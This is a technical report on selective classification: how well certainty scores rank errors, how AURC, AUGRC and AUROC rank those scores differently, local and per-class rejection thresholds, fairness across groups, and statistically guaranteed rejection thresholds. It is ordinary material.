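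The comparison did not include the normalized maximum logit or a temperature tuned for AURC. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the normalized maximum logit beat the logit margin by 0.025, a larger gain than distance gave on EVA. The networks and test data differ, so this doesn't prove that a better logit score would remove the advantage of distance. Testing that would require comparing the two scores on the same network and data.

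Distance scores also need many more labels than logit scores. On ordinary ImageNet images, CLIP's logit margin had a normalized AURC of 0.246. Adding Δ-KNN with about one labelled image per class barely changed this, at 0.245. The result improved to 0.229 with 1% of the training set, 0.200 with 10%, and 0.187 with all of it. Δ-MDS was much more sensitive to a shortage of labels, and with 1% of the data, combining it with the margin gave far worse results than the margin alone. A few hundred labelled images are probably better used to choose a logit score. Distance scores become worth trying with tens of thousands of labels, or if the system is likely to receive images from unknown classes.

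### Why the rankings disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the normalized maximum logit improves on the plain MSP by 0.27 but on the MSP with a well-chosen temperature by only 0.03. Researchers who tune a new method but not the MSP will therefore credit the method with gains that come from tuning. Results also depend on which networks are tested, because nothing beats the MSP on networks like VGG16, while almost everything does on underconfident ones.

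Rounding can also put the MSP at a disadvantage. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values just below 1. If the label's logit is more than about 17 above that of its only serious rival, the MSP rounds to exactly 1, and all such predictions tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC of a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859. Computing the softmax in 64 bits removed nearly all of the ties. The logit margin doesn't have this problem, so it can look better than the MSP just because of rounding.

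Methods that change the classifier are harder to compare because they can also change its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's developers reported that it detected errors better, as measured by AUROC, than averaging the MSP over repeated predictions with dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower than ConfidNet's on both datasets (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100).

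The choice of summary measure can reverse a ranking of certainty measures even when the classifier stays the same. AURC gives most weight to errors among the most confident predictions, as the first section showed. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. Unlike selective risk, generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones. AUGRC averages this over all levels of coverage, which gives the average share of inputs that end up as undetected errors.

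For the ten predictions from the start of the report, AUGRC is 0.11. Moving an error up one place in the ranking adds 0.01, wherever the error starts. AUGRC is the quantity that Franc and colleagues minimize to train a score that puts errors last, so for a fixed classifier without tied scores, it ranks certainty measures in the same order as AUROC. The two can disagree when the classifiers differ, because AUGRC also rewards accuracy. Traub and colleagues compared 13 certainty measures on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them.

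They also reject normalized AURC. For any one classifier, it ranks certainty measures exactly as AURC does, so it gives the same extra weight to the errors with the highest certainty. Cattelan and Silva prefer it for that reason, since tuning a measure for AUROC would optimize something other than selective risk. The choice of metric matters a great deal in an invented example, in which a classifier makes two errors in ten predictions and two certainty measures rank those errors differently.

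| | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 25% |

The two orders have the same AUROC and AUGRC, and the one on the right has a much better AURC. Yet at any coverage from 60% to 90%, the order on the left results in half as many accepted errors. A clinic that plans to accept about 80% of its cases should compare certainty measures by their selective risk near that coverage, regardless of which area metric the published rankings use.

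## What if the same score means different things in different regions?

If the same score means different things in different regions of the input space, a single threshold can reject safe predictions in one region while accepting risky ones in another. Setting a separate threshold for each region or recalibrating each one often fixes this. Both remedies help most with simple models that measure certainty on one scale everywhere, and they need enough labelled examples in every region. When the regions are groups of people, a single threshold can also widen accuracy gaps between them.

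### The pearl necklace

Fischer and colleagues designed an artificial dataset, the pearl necklace, to show the problem. Each of its five classes is a round cluster of normally distributed points in a plane, and the clusters' centres lie on a horizontal line.

| Cluster | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the centre | 2 | 44 | 85 | 100 | 136 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 7 | 11 |

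Suppose the classes are equally common and a classifier has one prototype at each centre. The next table gives RelSim, calculated from squared distances, for three inputs on the line.

| Position | Label | d⁺ | d⁻ | RelSim | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | B | 400 | 441 | 0.05 | above 0.999 |
| 112 | D | 144 | 576 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 90 | C | 25 | 100 | 0.60 | almost 0 |

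The input at 64 lies almost halfway between the prototypes of B and C, so its RelSim is close to zero. But points of C rarely lie more than 2 from their centre, and this input is 21 away, so the label B is almost certainly right. The input at 112 is much closer to D's prototype than to E's, but E's points are spread widely enough that some could fall there. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.60 therefore rejects the safer of these two predictions and accepts the riskier one.

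The input at 90 has the same RelSim as the input at 112, but it lies ten standard deviations from the centre of C, so the label C is practically always wrong there. RelSim ignores how far each cluster spreads.

### One threshold per cell

A local rejection rule divides the input space into regions and gives each its own threshold. For prototype classifiers, Fischer and colleagues use the Voronoi cells as regions, so the rule rejects an input x in cell j if r(x) < θ_j. In the pearl necklace, the cells are vertical strips that meet halfway between neighbouring centres, so it is easy to calculate how much local thresholds can help.

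Without rejection, the classifier is right 90% of the time. The cell around B contains almost no errors, so rejecting points there would discard correct predictions. About 88% of the errors fall in the cells around A and C. Most of these errors are points from the wide clusters B and D that lie in a narrow cluster's cell, usually far from its prototype.

Rejecting predictions that score below 0.95 in the cells of A and C, and none elsewhere, removes nearly all of these errors and almost no correct predictions. This rule rejects 8% of the inputs and raises the accuracy to 98%. A global threshold that rejects as many inputs raises it only to about 93%, because more than half of the predictions it rejects are correct. A global threshold of 0.95 would reject more than 90% of the correct predictions in B's cell.

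### Choosing the thresholds together

In practice nobody knows the clusters, so the thresholds have to come from labelled examples. Within one cell this is simple. We sort the predictions by certainty and raise the threshold from the bottom. Moving it past an error adds no false rejects (correct predictions rejected), so the only thresholds worth considering are those just before the next correct prediction. Each cell then has a short list of thresholds, showing how many errors are caught for each number of false rejects.

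Fischer and colleagues give this example with three cells:

| False rejects in the cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in cell 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Errors caught in cell 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Errors caught in cell 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The thresholds (1, 1, 1), which allow one false reject in each cell, catch 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors. The thresholds (0, 0, 3) also allow three false rejects in total, but they catch 3 + 2 + 20 = 25 errors. Every threshold in both combinations is the best in its cell for that number of false rejects, so optimizing each cell separately isn't enough.

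Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. Seven cells with 300 correct predictions each have about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Fischer and colleagues avoid this with dynamic programming, which adds one cell at a time and remembers the best result so far for each total number of false rejects. Let e_j(i) be the number of errors caught in cell j with i false rejects, and M(n, j) the most errors that the first j cells can catch with n false rejects in total. Then

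M(n, j) = max over i of [M(n − i, j − 1) + e_j(i)].

In the example, cells 1 and 2 together can catch 5, 6, 9 or 11 errors with 0, 1, 2 or 3 false rejects. To find the best result for three false rejects in all three cells, we compare the four ways of dividing them:

- none in cell 3: 11 + 1 = 12
- one in cell 3: 9 + 2 = 11
- two in cell 3: 6 + 10 = 16
- three in cell 3: 5 + 20 = 25

The running time is proportional to the number of correct predictions times the number of cells times the number of options in the largest cell. The seven cells above take about 2,100 × 7 × 300, or 4.4 million, steps. With a fixed number of cells, doubling the data quadruples the running time. Fischer points out that the problem is a version of the knapsack problem, in which we must pick exactly one item from each of several groups without exceeding a limit.

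Fischer and colleagues also propose a faster greedy method. It first catches all the errors it can without any false rejects, which is six in the example. It then repeatedly raises the threshold in the cell where the next false reject catches the most additional errors. If several cells tie, it compares them over the next two false rejects, then three, and so on until the tie is broken. In the example, the next false reject would catch one more error in any of the cells. Two false rejects would catch nine more in cell 3 but only four in cell 2 and three in cell 1, so the method allows two in cell 3, and then a third. At each step, it also checks whether putting all the false rejects so far in a single cell would catch more errors.

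After sorting, the greedy method takes time proportional to the number of correct predictions times the number of cells, about 15,000 steps for the seven cells. It can miss the best combination. With six false rejects in the three-cell example, it chooses (1, 2, 3) and catches 30 errors, while (3, 0, 3) catches 31. But on the datasets Fischer tested, its accuracy-reject curves were nearly the same as the exact method's. In all but two cases, the mean squared difference corresponds to a typical gap of less than half a percentage point. The exact method was visibly better only on Tecator and Haberman, mostly at rejection rates too high to be useful.

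### Which models gain

Fischer and colleagues compared local with global thresholds on the two artificial datasets and on the same real datasets as in their 2014 study of certainty measures. They used Conf with RSLVQ, and RelSim with GMLVQ and LGMLVQ, with one prototype per class. They set the thresholds on training data and measured accuracy on held-out data, averaging over 100 runs.

On the pearl necklace dataset, local thresholds greatly improved RSLVQ and GMLVQ, although neither matched the ideal rule based on the true posteriors. LGMLVQ matched that rule with either global or local thresholds. Fischer and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since only LGMLVQ adapts its distance measure to each prototype.

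Local scaling divides each squared distance by the variance of the prototype's cluster. For the input at 64, the distance to B becomes 400/400 = 1. The nearest rival is now D, at 36²/49 = 26.4, because C is so compact that its scaled distance is over 1,700. RelSim rises from 0.05 to 0.93. For the input at 112, the distances to D and E become 2.9 and 4.8, and RelSim falls from 0.60 to 0.24. The safer prediction now has the higher score, so one threshold can work for both inputs. The input at 90 also gets the label D, which is right 98% of the time.

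On the two Gaussian clusters, local and global thresholds produced almost identical curves for all the LVQ models. Among the real datasets, local thresholds clearly helped RSLVQ and GMLVQ on Image Segmentation, and RSLVQ on COIL-20. They helped GMLVQ slightly on Tecator, where rejecting 10% of the samples raised accuracy from about 92% to 94%. On Haberman, all the LVQ models had the same curve as an SVM until they had rejected about a quarter of the patients.

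Fischer's thesis adds decision trees, which split the input space into boxes with a series of tests such as "is the first feature below 3?". Each box gets its own threshold, and the certainty measure is the distance to the nearest boundary with another class. Local thresholds helped trees considerably, even on the Gaussian clusters. SVMs, like LGMLVQ, gained little, which fits the idea that flexible models already adapt to local differences.

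On the adrenal tumour data, local thresholds made almost no difference to GMLVQ until it had rejected about 10% of the patients. Beyond that, they raised accuracy more than a global threshold did, and the curve became comparable to an SVM's. The curves are averages over 1,000 random splits, but each test set had only about 15 patients and all the splits draw on the same 147 people, so the result is less certain than it might seem from the number of splits. GMLVQ had one prototype for benign tumours and one for malignant ones, so the local thresholds were just one threshold per predicted class.

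### Recalibrating each region

If higher scores mean that predictions are more likely to be correct within each cell, the swap argument from the section on Chow's rule implies that the best local thresholds reject predictions below the same probability of being correct in every cell. When the score is this probability, a single global threshold is enough. The true maximum posterior is this probability for a classifier that always picks the most probable class. For any other score, the same probability can correspond to different values in different cells. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly state that a global threshold assumes the confidence score is equally accurate and calibrated over the whole input space.

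They also mention that, instead of using local thresholds, we can recalibrate the score so that one threshold suffices. Platt scaling or isotonic regression fitted to all the data can't do this for the pearl necklace. Both corrections preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties, so neither can put the prediction with a RelSim of 0.05 above the one with 0.60. But we can fit a separate correction in each cell. In B's cell, almost every label is right, so the correction would map all values of RelSim to nearly 1. In C's cell, labels are mostly wrong below a RelSim of 0.95 and mostly right above 0.98, so the correction would rise steeply between these values.

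A threshold of 0.75 on the corrected scores rejects the same predictions as a set of local thresholds, each set where its cell's correction passes 0.75. The advantage of recalibrating is that Chow's formula gives the threshold directly from the costs, and users see a number they can interpret. But if each cell's correction is an increasing function, it can't improve the ranking of predictions within that cell. Smaller cells would help, but they contain fewer examples.

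### When the regions are too small

Thresholds for small regions can easily fit chance patterns. Suppose a score is useless, so it orders predictions randomly, and we have 1,000 labelled predictions, of which 100 are wrong. In one sorted list, an average of 100/901, or 0.11, errors score below every correct prediction. If we divide the predictions into 50 cells of 20, each with two errors, the average is 2/19 per cell, or about 5.3 in total. Local thresholds therefore appear to catch about five errors without rejecting any correct predictions, but on new data 90% of the predictions they reject would be correct.

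Fischer found signs of such overfitting on Haberman, though only at rejection rates above 80%. A different problem arose with very accurate classifiers. The SVM made no errors on the COIL-20 training data, so there was no basis for setting the thresholds. On Tecator, the SVM's thresholds had no effect on the test data. The problem arises partly because the thresholds are set on the same data that trained the classifier, where it makes fewer errors than on new inputs. The classifier would make more errors on a separate labelled set, but each cell would still need enough of them to set its threshold.

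The amount of data needed therefore depends more on the number of errors in each region than on the region's size. A region with 200 labelled predictions and 99% accuracy contains about two errors, which is too few to set a threshold reliably. It seems safer to merge that region with a neighbour or use the global threshold there.

### One threshold per class

A simple way to keep the regions large is to use one for each predicted class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) proposed this for cases where the estimated posteriors are more inflated for some classes than for others, as in the forest and water example from the section on Chow's rule.

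They prove that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's rule applied to the same estimates. This guarantee is weak, because setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. In practice, class thresholds help only if one can find a set that also beats Chow's rule on new data.

Their search resembles the greedy method for cells. It starts with thresholds so low that they reject nothing. At each step, it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when no change improves accuracy without exceeding the user's maximum rejection rate.

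Fumera and colleagues tested the method on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell, England. Each pixel had 15 measurements, six optical and nine from radar, and the task was to tell apart sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. With both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. But Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Some of the advantage must come from this choice, though five thresholds can't overfit that many pixels very badly.

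### Groups of people

Regions can also be groups of people, and a threshold that works well on average may work badly for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five image and text datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies the correct answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment.

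Jones and colleagues trained ordinary networks, accepted the predictions with the highest MSP, and followed the accuracy of each group as coverage fell. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results for the worst group varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network rejected more.
- On the X-rays, on online comments and on photographs of birds, it rose at some coverages and fell at others.
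- On MultiNLI, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network rejected half of all inputs. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence of a prediction if it is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they define the confidence as half the log odds of the predicted label, so it is 0 at an MSP of 0.5 and 1 at an MSP of 0.88. A threshold τ rejects all predictions with margins between −τ and τ. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical groups with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1.

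| Mean margin | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last row, most margins are negative, so confident predictions are wrong more often than uncertain ones, and rejection lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, rejection steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. The theorem doesn't apply to the groups whose accuracy first rose and then fell, because their margins were not symmetric.

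Rejecting predictions could in itself explain part of the widening gap, so Jones and colleagues compared each network with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. If a network accepts 60% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones, then in a group with 65% accuracy, the reference would accept correct predictions for 39% of the cases and wrong ones for 7%, for a selective accuracy of 85%. The networks did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

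Separate thresholds for each group can't solve the problem on CelebA, because raising the threshold lowers the worst group's accuracy. They also require knowing each person's group when the system is in use. Jones and colleagues instead trained networks to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which requires group labels only for the training data. The resulting networks had similar accuracies across groups, and rejection then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, although it still fell slightly short of the reference on two.

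Groups can differ in coverage as well as accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a system rejects their cases more often. Those cases may get more attention from a specialist or just wait longer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports the error rate of the worst group and the gap between overall coverage and the coverage of the least accepted group. If a system accepts 80% of all cases but 50% of one group's, the gap is 30 percentage points, and a low error rate in that group may only mean that the system rejected the group's harder cases.

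The same study reports a group's error rate, with a 95% interval, only if the system accepted at least 25 cases from that group. Even with 25 cases, two errors are compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 25%. For very small groups, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes relying on the broader groups they belong to instead of rejecting their cases for lack of evidence.

### Scores that mean the same in every group

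A single threshold can guarantee accuracy in every group if the score has the same meaning in all of them. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) calls this property sufficiency. Once we know a person's score, knowing their group tells us nothing more about the outcome. If a score is calibrated within each group and we accept only predictions scored at least 0.9, every group's accepted predictions are right at least 90% of the time, because their average score is at least 0.9. Coverage can still differ, since one group may have more hard cases than another.

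Calibrating each group separately works if the groups don't overlap. But a patient can be over 70, female and from a rural area, and a correction for one of these groups may spoil the calibration of another. Multicalibration requires accurate scores in all of the groups at once. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, define the multicalibration error for a two-class problem as the largest value, over a chosen set of functions c, of

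|average of (y − p(x)) × c(x)|.

Here y is the outcome, p(x) is the predicted probability that y is 1, and c(x) lies between −1 and 1. Setting c(x) to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else tests whether the group's average score is right. If c also depends on p(x), it can test different levels of the score separately.

To apply this to rejection, let y be 1 if the classifier's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the earlier example of grouping loss, every photograph scored 0.8, but the labels were right 99% of the time by day and 61% at night. Let c(x) be 1 by day and −1 at night. The average of y − p(x) is zero, but the average of c(x)(y − p(x)) is 0.19, which reveals the problem. Adding 0.19 × c(x) to each score corrects it to 0.99 by day and 0.61 at night.

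Such a function is harder to find when nobody knows which groups matter. One way to find it is to use the link, mentioned earlier, with predicting a model's own errors. A predicted probability p implies an estimate of the model's expected squared error, p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a score of 0.8. In the example, the real expected error is 0.046 by day and 0.274 at night. A second model that can tell day from night could learn these values and predict the error more accurately than the first model's estimate.

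Gollakota and colleagues measure this advantage by how much the second model reduces the average squared error of the loss estimates. Here it is 0.114², or 0.013. They prove that an advantage of α implies a multicalibration error of at least α/2. The function that reveals this error is the difference between the two loss estimates, multiplied by 1 − 2p(x). Conversely, an error of β found with a function of this form yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². An error of 0.05 may therefore give an advantage of only 0.0025, which would be hard to detect in a small sample.

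The test has a blind spot at p = 1/2, where the factor 1 − 2p(x) is zero. The squared error there is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the model's estimate of its loss is exactly right even if the probability is badly wrong. A group with scores of 0.5 and a true accuracy of 90% would pass the test, yet a threshold of 0.75 would needlessly reject all its cases. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

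They tested the connection on two public datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing calls. The first had 13 subgroups and the second had 15, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's worst subgroup was more poorly calibrated. For naive Bayes, SVMs and decision trees, the advantage was also larger in the worse-calibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

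A classifier can pass this test and still have regions where its score is misleading, because the result depends on the information available to the second model. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a network trained on X-rays from many other hospitals. The network may be multicalibrated for every group one can recognize from an X-ray. But the hospital also has patient histories and doctors' notes, and a simple model that uses them may identify patients for whom the network's score is too high.

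## How should a rejection threshold be chosen, and what can it guarantee?

We can set a rejection threshold from how much worse an error is than a rejection, from a target coverage (the share of predictions accepted), or from a limit on the error rate. Weighing errors against rejections gives the right threshold only if the scores near it are accurate probabilities. Setting a target coverage requires only a sample of scores, without labels. Limiting the error rate requires labelled examples, but it works with any score and can come with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee applies to accepted predictions on average, and it no longer holds if the data change.

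### Costs, coverage or error rate

Suppose an error costs a clinic 10 and a specialist's review costs 1. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If predictions scored 0.92 are right 92% of the time, accepting one costs 0.8 on average, less than a review. If they are right only 80% of the time, accepting one costs 2 on average, twice as much as a review, but the clinic would still accept it because 0.92 is above the threshold. Accepting 1,500 such predictions would cost the clinic about 1,500 more than reviewing them all.

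A wrong score does harm only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold (see the section on Chow's rule), so the best check is to label some predictions with scores near the threshold. If 80 out of 100 predictions scored about 0.92 are right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably below 90%. The ECE can easily miss this overconfidence because it averages over all scores.

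If the costs are hard to state, we can choose a target coverage instead. Pugnana and colleagues describe the usual method, which sets the threshold at a percentile of held-out scores. To accept 80% of inputs, we sort 1,000 scores and put the threshold just above the 200th lowest. Coverage on new inputs will typically be within one or two percentage points of 80%. Since this takes no labels, a clinic can repeat it every week on recent cases. But the method doesn't control the error rate among accepted inputs, which could be 3% or 30%.

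To limit the error rate, we label a held-out sample and find the lowest threshold at which few enough of the accepted predictions are wrong. The score doesn't have to be a probability. A threshold of 0.37 on RelSim is as good as a threshold on a posterior if the accepted predictions are equally accurate. But the sample may contain fewer errors than usual by chance.

### How many labelled cases are enough?

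Suppose we fix the threshold in advance and want to show that fewer than 1% of accepted labels are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if we check 299 accepted cases and find no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

With one error, the same conclusion takes 473 cases, and with two it takes 628. In general, if k of n accepted cases are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is the value b that solves

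Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, here 0.05. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. Only accepted cases count, so there is no need to label the rejected ones.

A good classifier can still fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed for a good chance of passing. If the limit is 10%, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 accepted cases to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence.

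### Correcting for the search

We usually try many thresholds and keep the lowest one that passes, which makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds all had an error rate of exactly 1%, each might have up to a 5% chance of passing. If we tested each on separate data, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. In practice we test them on the same data, so the results are correlated and the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

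Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the number of tests by using a binary search. Given m labelled predictions, their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, works as follows:

1. Sort the predictions by score and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted predictions and compute the bound b, using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
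3. If b is below the error limit, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining lower scores. Otherwise, try a higher one in the same way.
4. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 labelled predictions, k is 13. Dividing δ by 13 limits each test's chance of a wrong conclusion to δ/13, so the chance that any of the 13 tests is wrong is at most δ. If no threshold meets the limit, the returned bound will be above the limit, so the user has to check the bound.

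The proof has a weak point: it treats each threshold as fixed, but from the second step on, the search uses the labels to choose the threshold. A strict correction would have to cover every threshold the search could have reached. Dividing δ by the number of candidate thresholds (a Bonferroni correction) does this, but it requires many more cases.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a better solution, fixed-sequence testing. We test the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, from strict to lenient, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because the procedure can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

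The table lists how many accepted cases, all classified correctly, each approach needs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

| Procedure | δ used in each test | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 299 |
| Binary search over 5,000 predictions | 0.05/13 | 554 |
| Bonferroni correction for 5,000 thresholds | 0.05/5,000 | 1,146 |
| Fixed sequence, from strict to lenient | 0.05 | 299 |

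Fixed-sequence testing can stop too early. If the strictest threshold accepts only 200 labelled cases, it fails the test even with no errors, and the procedure never tries looser thresholds that might have passed. The sequence should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass. Another option is to start at several thresholds and divide δ among them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their algorithm on image networks, with the MSP as the score and δ = 0.001. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 images for the CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet, and measured coverage on separate test images.

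| Error limit | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | not needed | 60% | 65% |

The error rate on the test images was below the returned bound every time, so the weak point in the proof caused no visible problem in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the network was already 93.5% accurate, so a 10% error limit required no rejections.

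### Conformal methods

The tests above limit the chance of choosing a bad threshold, whereas conformal methods usually control an average. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition.

Applied to rejection, their method chooses the lowest threshold for which

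(accepted errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled cases and α is the limit. The added 1 treats the new case as if it were an accepted error. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 2%, the rule allows up to 19 accepted errors. The chance that the new case becomes an accepted error is then at most 2%, averaged over all the labelled samples we might have drawn. For a particular sample, the chance may be higher.

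This limit applies to errors per incoming case, not per accepted case. A system that accepts 100 out of 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong has an error rate of 2% by the first measure and 20% by the second. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call these the marginal and the selective deployment risk. The marginal risk suits an organization with a fixed cap on total harm, but a doctor looking at an accepted label needs the selective risk.

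Conformal risk control can't limit the selective risk directly, because its proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold can reject a correct prediction and so raise the selective risk, as in the list of ten predictions at the start of the report. We can instead assign a loss of 1 to each accepted error, 0 to each accepted correct prediction, and α to each rejection. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But this loss doesn't meet the requirement either, because the loss for a correct prediction rises from 0 to α when the threshold passes its score.

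*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two general repairs. The first replaces each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the same or any stricter threshold, which keeps the guarantee for finite samples. This repair is useless for rejection because it gives every correct prediction a loss of α at all thresholds. The average loss plus the correction for the new case then always exceeds α, so the method rejects everything. The second repair adjusts only the average loss. It is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

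*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the labelled sample, then estimates how much that threshold depends on any single case. If removing one case hardly moves the threshold, the error rate can't exceed the limit by much. The threshold is usually this stable when the score ranks predictions well, because the error rate then crosses the limit once and moves away from it. With a poor score, the error rate may stay close to the limit, and removing one case can move the threshold a long way.

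In a test on ImageNet with a ResNet-152, 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.006. It raised selective accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test, with a δ of 0.1, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. But its guarantee is stronger, because it limits the chance of choosing a threshold that misses the target. The correction is estimated by resampling the labelled data, and Angelopoulos leaves open whether this estimate can be proved reliable.

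Bai and Jin instead compute a number E ≥ 0 for each new case from its score and the labelled data. The product of E and the case's unknown loss is at most 1 on average. To limit the marginal risk to α, we can accept a case if E ≥ 1/α. Its loss is then at most α times that product, so the average loss from accepted cases is at most α. To limit the selective risk, they apply a multiple-testing procedure to the E values of a whole batch. This limits the error rate among accepted cases on average over many batches, counting a batch with no accepted cases as zero. Both guarantees hold for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the cost of following up an inactive drug candidate. They also hold for any score, though a better score lets us accept more cases.

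*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) makes the two decisions in separate stages. The first stage selects which inputs to accept, using a rule that treats labelled and new cases alike. This keeps the selected cases exchangeable, so the second stage can use ordinary conformal risk control to limit a further loss on them. If the first stage selects too few labelled cases, the second has too little data for calibration.

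### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees concern averages, so a system can meet them even if its error rate is high for one group. For example, if a tenth of the accepted scans come from an old scanner and have an error rate of 41%, and the rest have an error rate of 1%, the system still meets a limit of 5%.

A separate guarantee for each group would reveal this, but it would require more labels. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted cases each group needs for an error limit of 10% and an 80% chance of passing in each group, with a total δ of 0.05 shared equally among the groups. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 cases, while five groups need 287 each and fifty need 450 each. The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters far more than the number of groups. With fifty groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407 cases.

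The guarantees also don't ensure useful coverage. If a classifier is wrong 20% of the time and its score is random, the error rate among accepted predictions is 20% at every threshold, and more data won't bring it below 10%. With a weak score, the system may have to reject almost everything to meet the limit. The next table shows the coverage that Priye and colleagues could certify for four systems, averaged over ten random splits of the labelled data.

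| System | Accuracy without rejection | Target 80% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model calling software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin lesion images | 86% | 100% | 52% |
| Recommendations | 76% | 65% | 32% |

The tool-calling model was more accurate than the recommender, but at a 90% accuracy target its certified coverage was about half as high. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, it could have reached a coverage of 0.83/0.90, or 92%. Poor ranking is a likely reason for the shortfall, although the amount of labelled data also affects certified coverage.

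The classifier, the score and the order in which we test the thresholds also have to stay fixed during testing. If a company retrains its network, the guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds, even if the new network is more accurate.

### When the data change

A guarantee applies only to inputs from the same source as the labelled sample. Rabanser found that the more CIFAR-10 images were damaged, the further the accuracy-coverage curve fell below that of a perfect ordering. A threshold chosen on the original images will then accept more errors on the damaged ones than it should.

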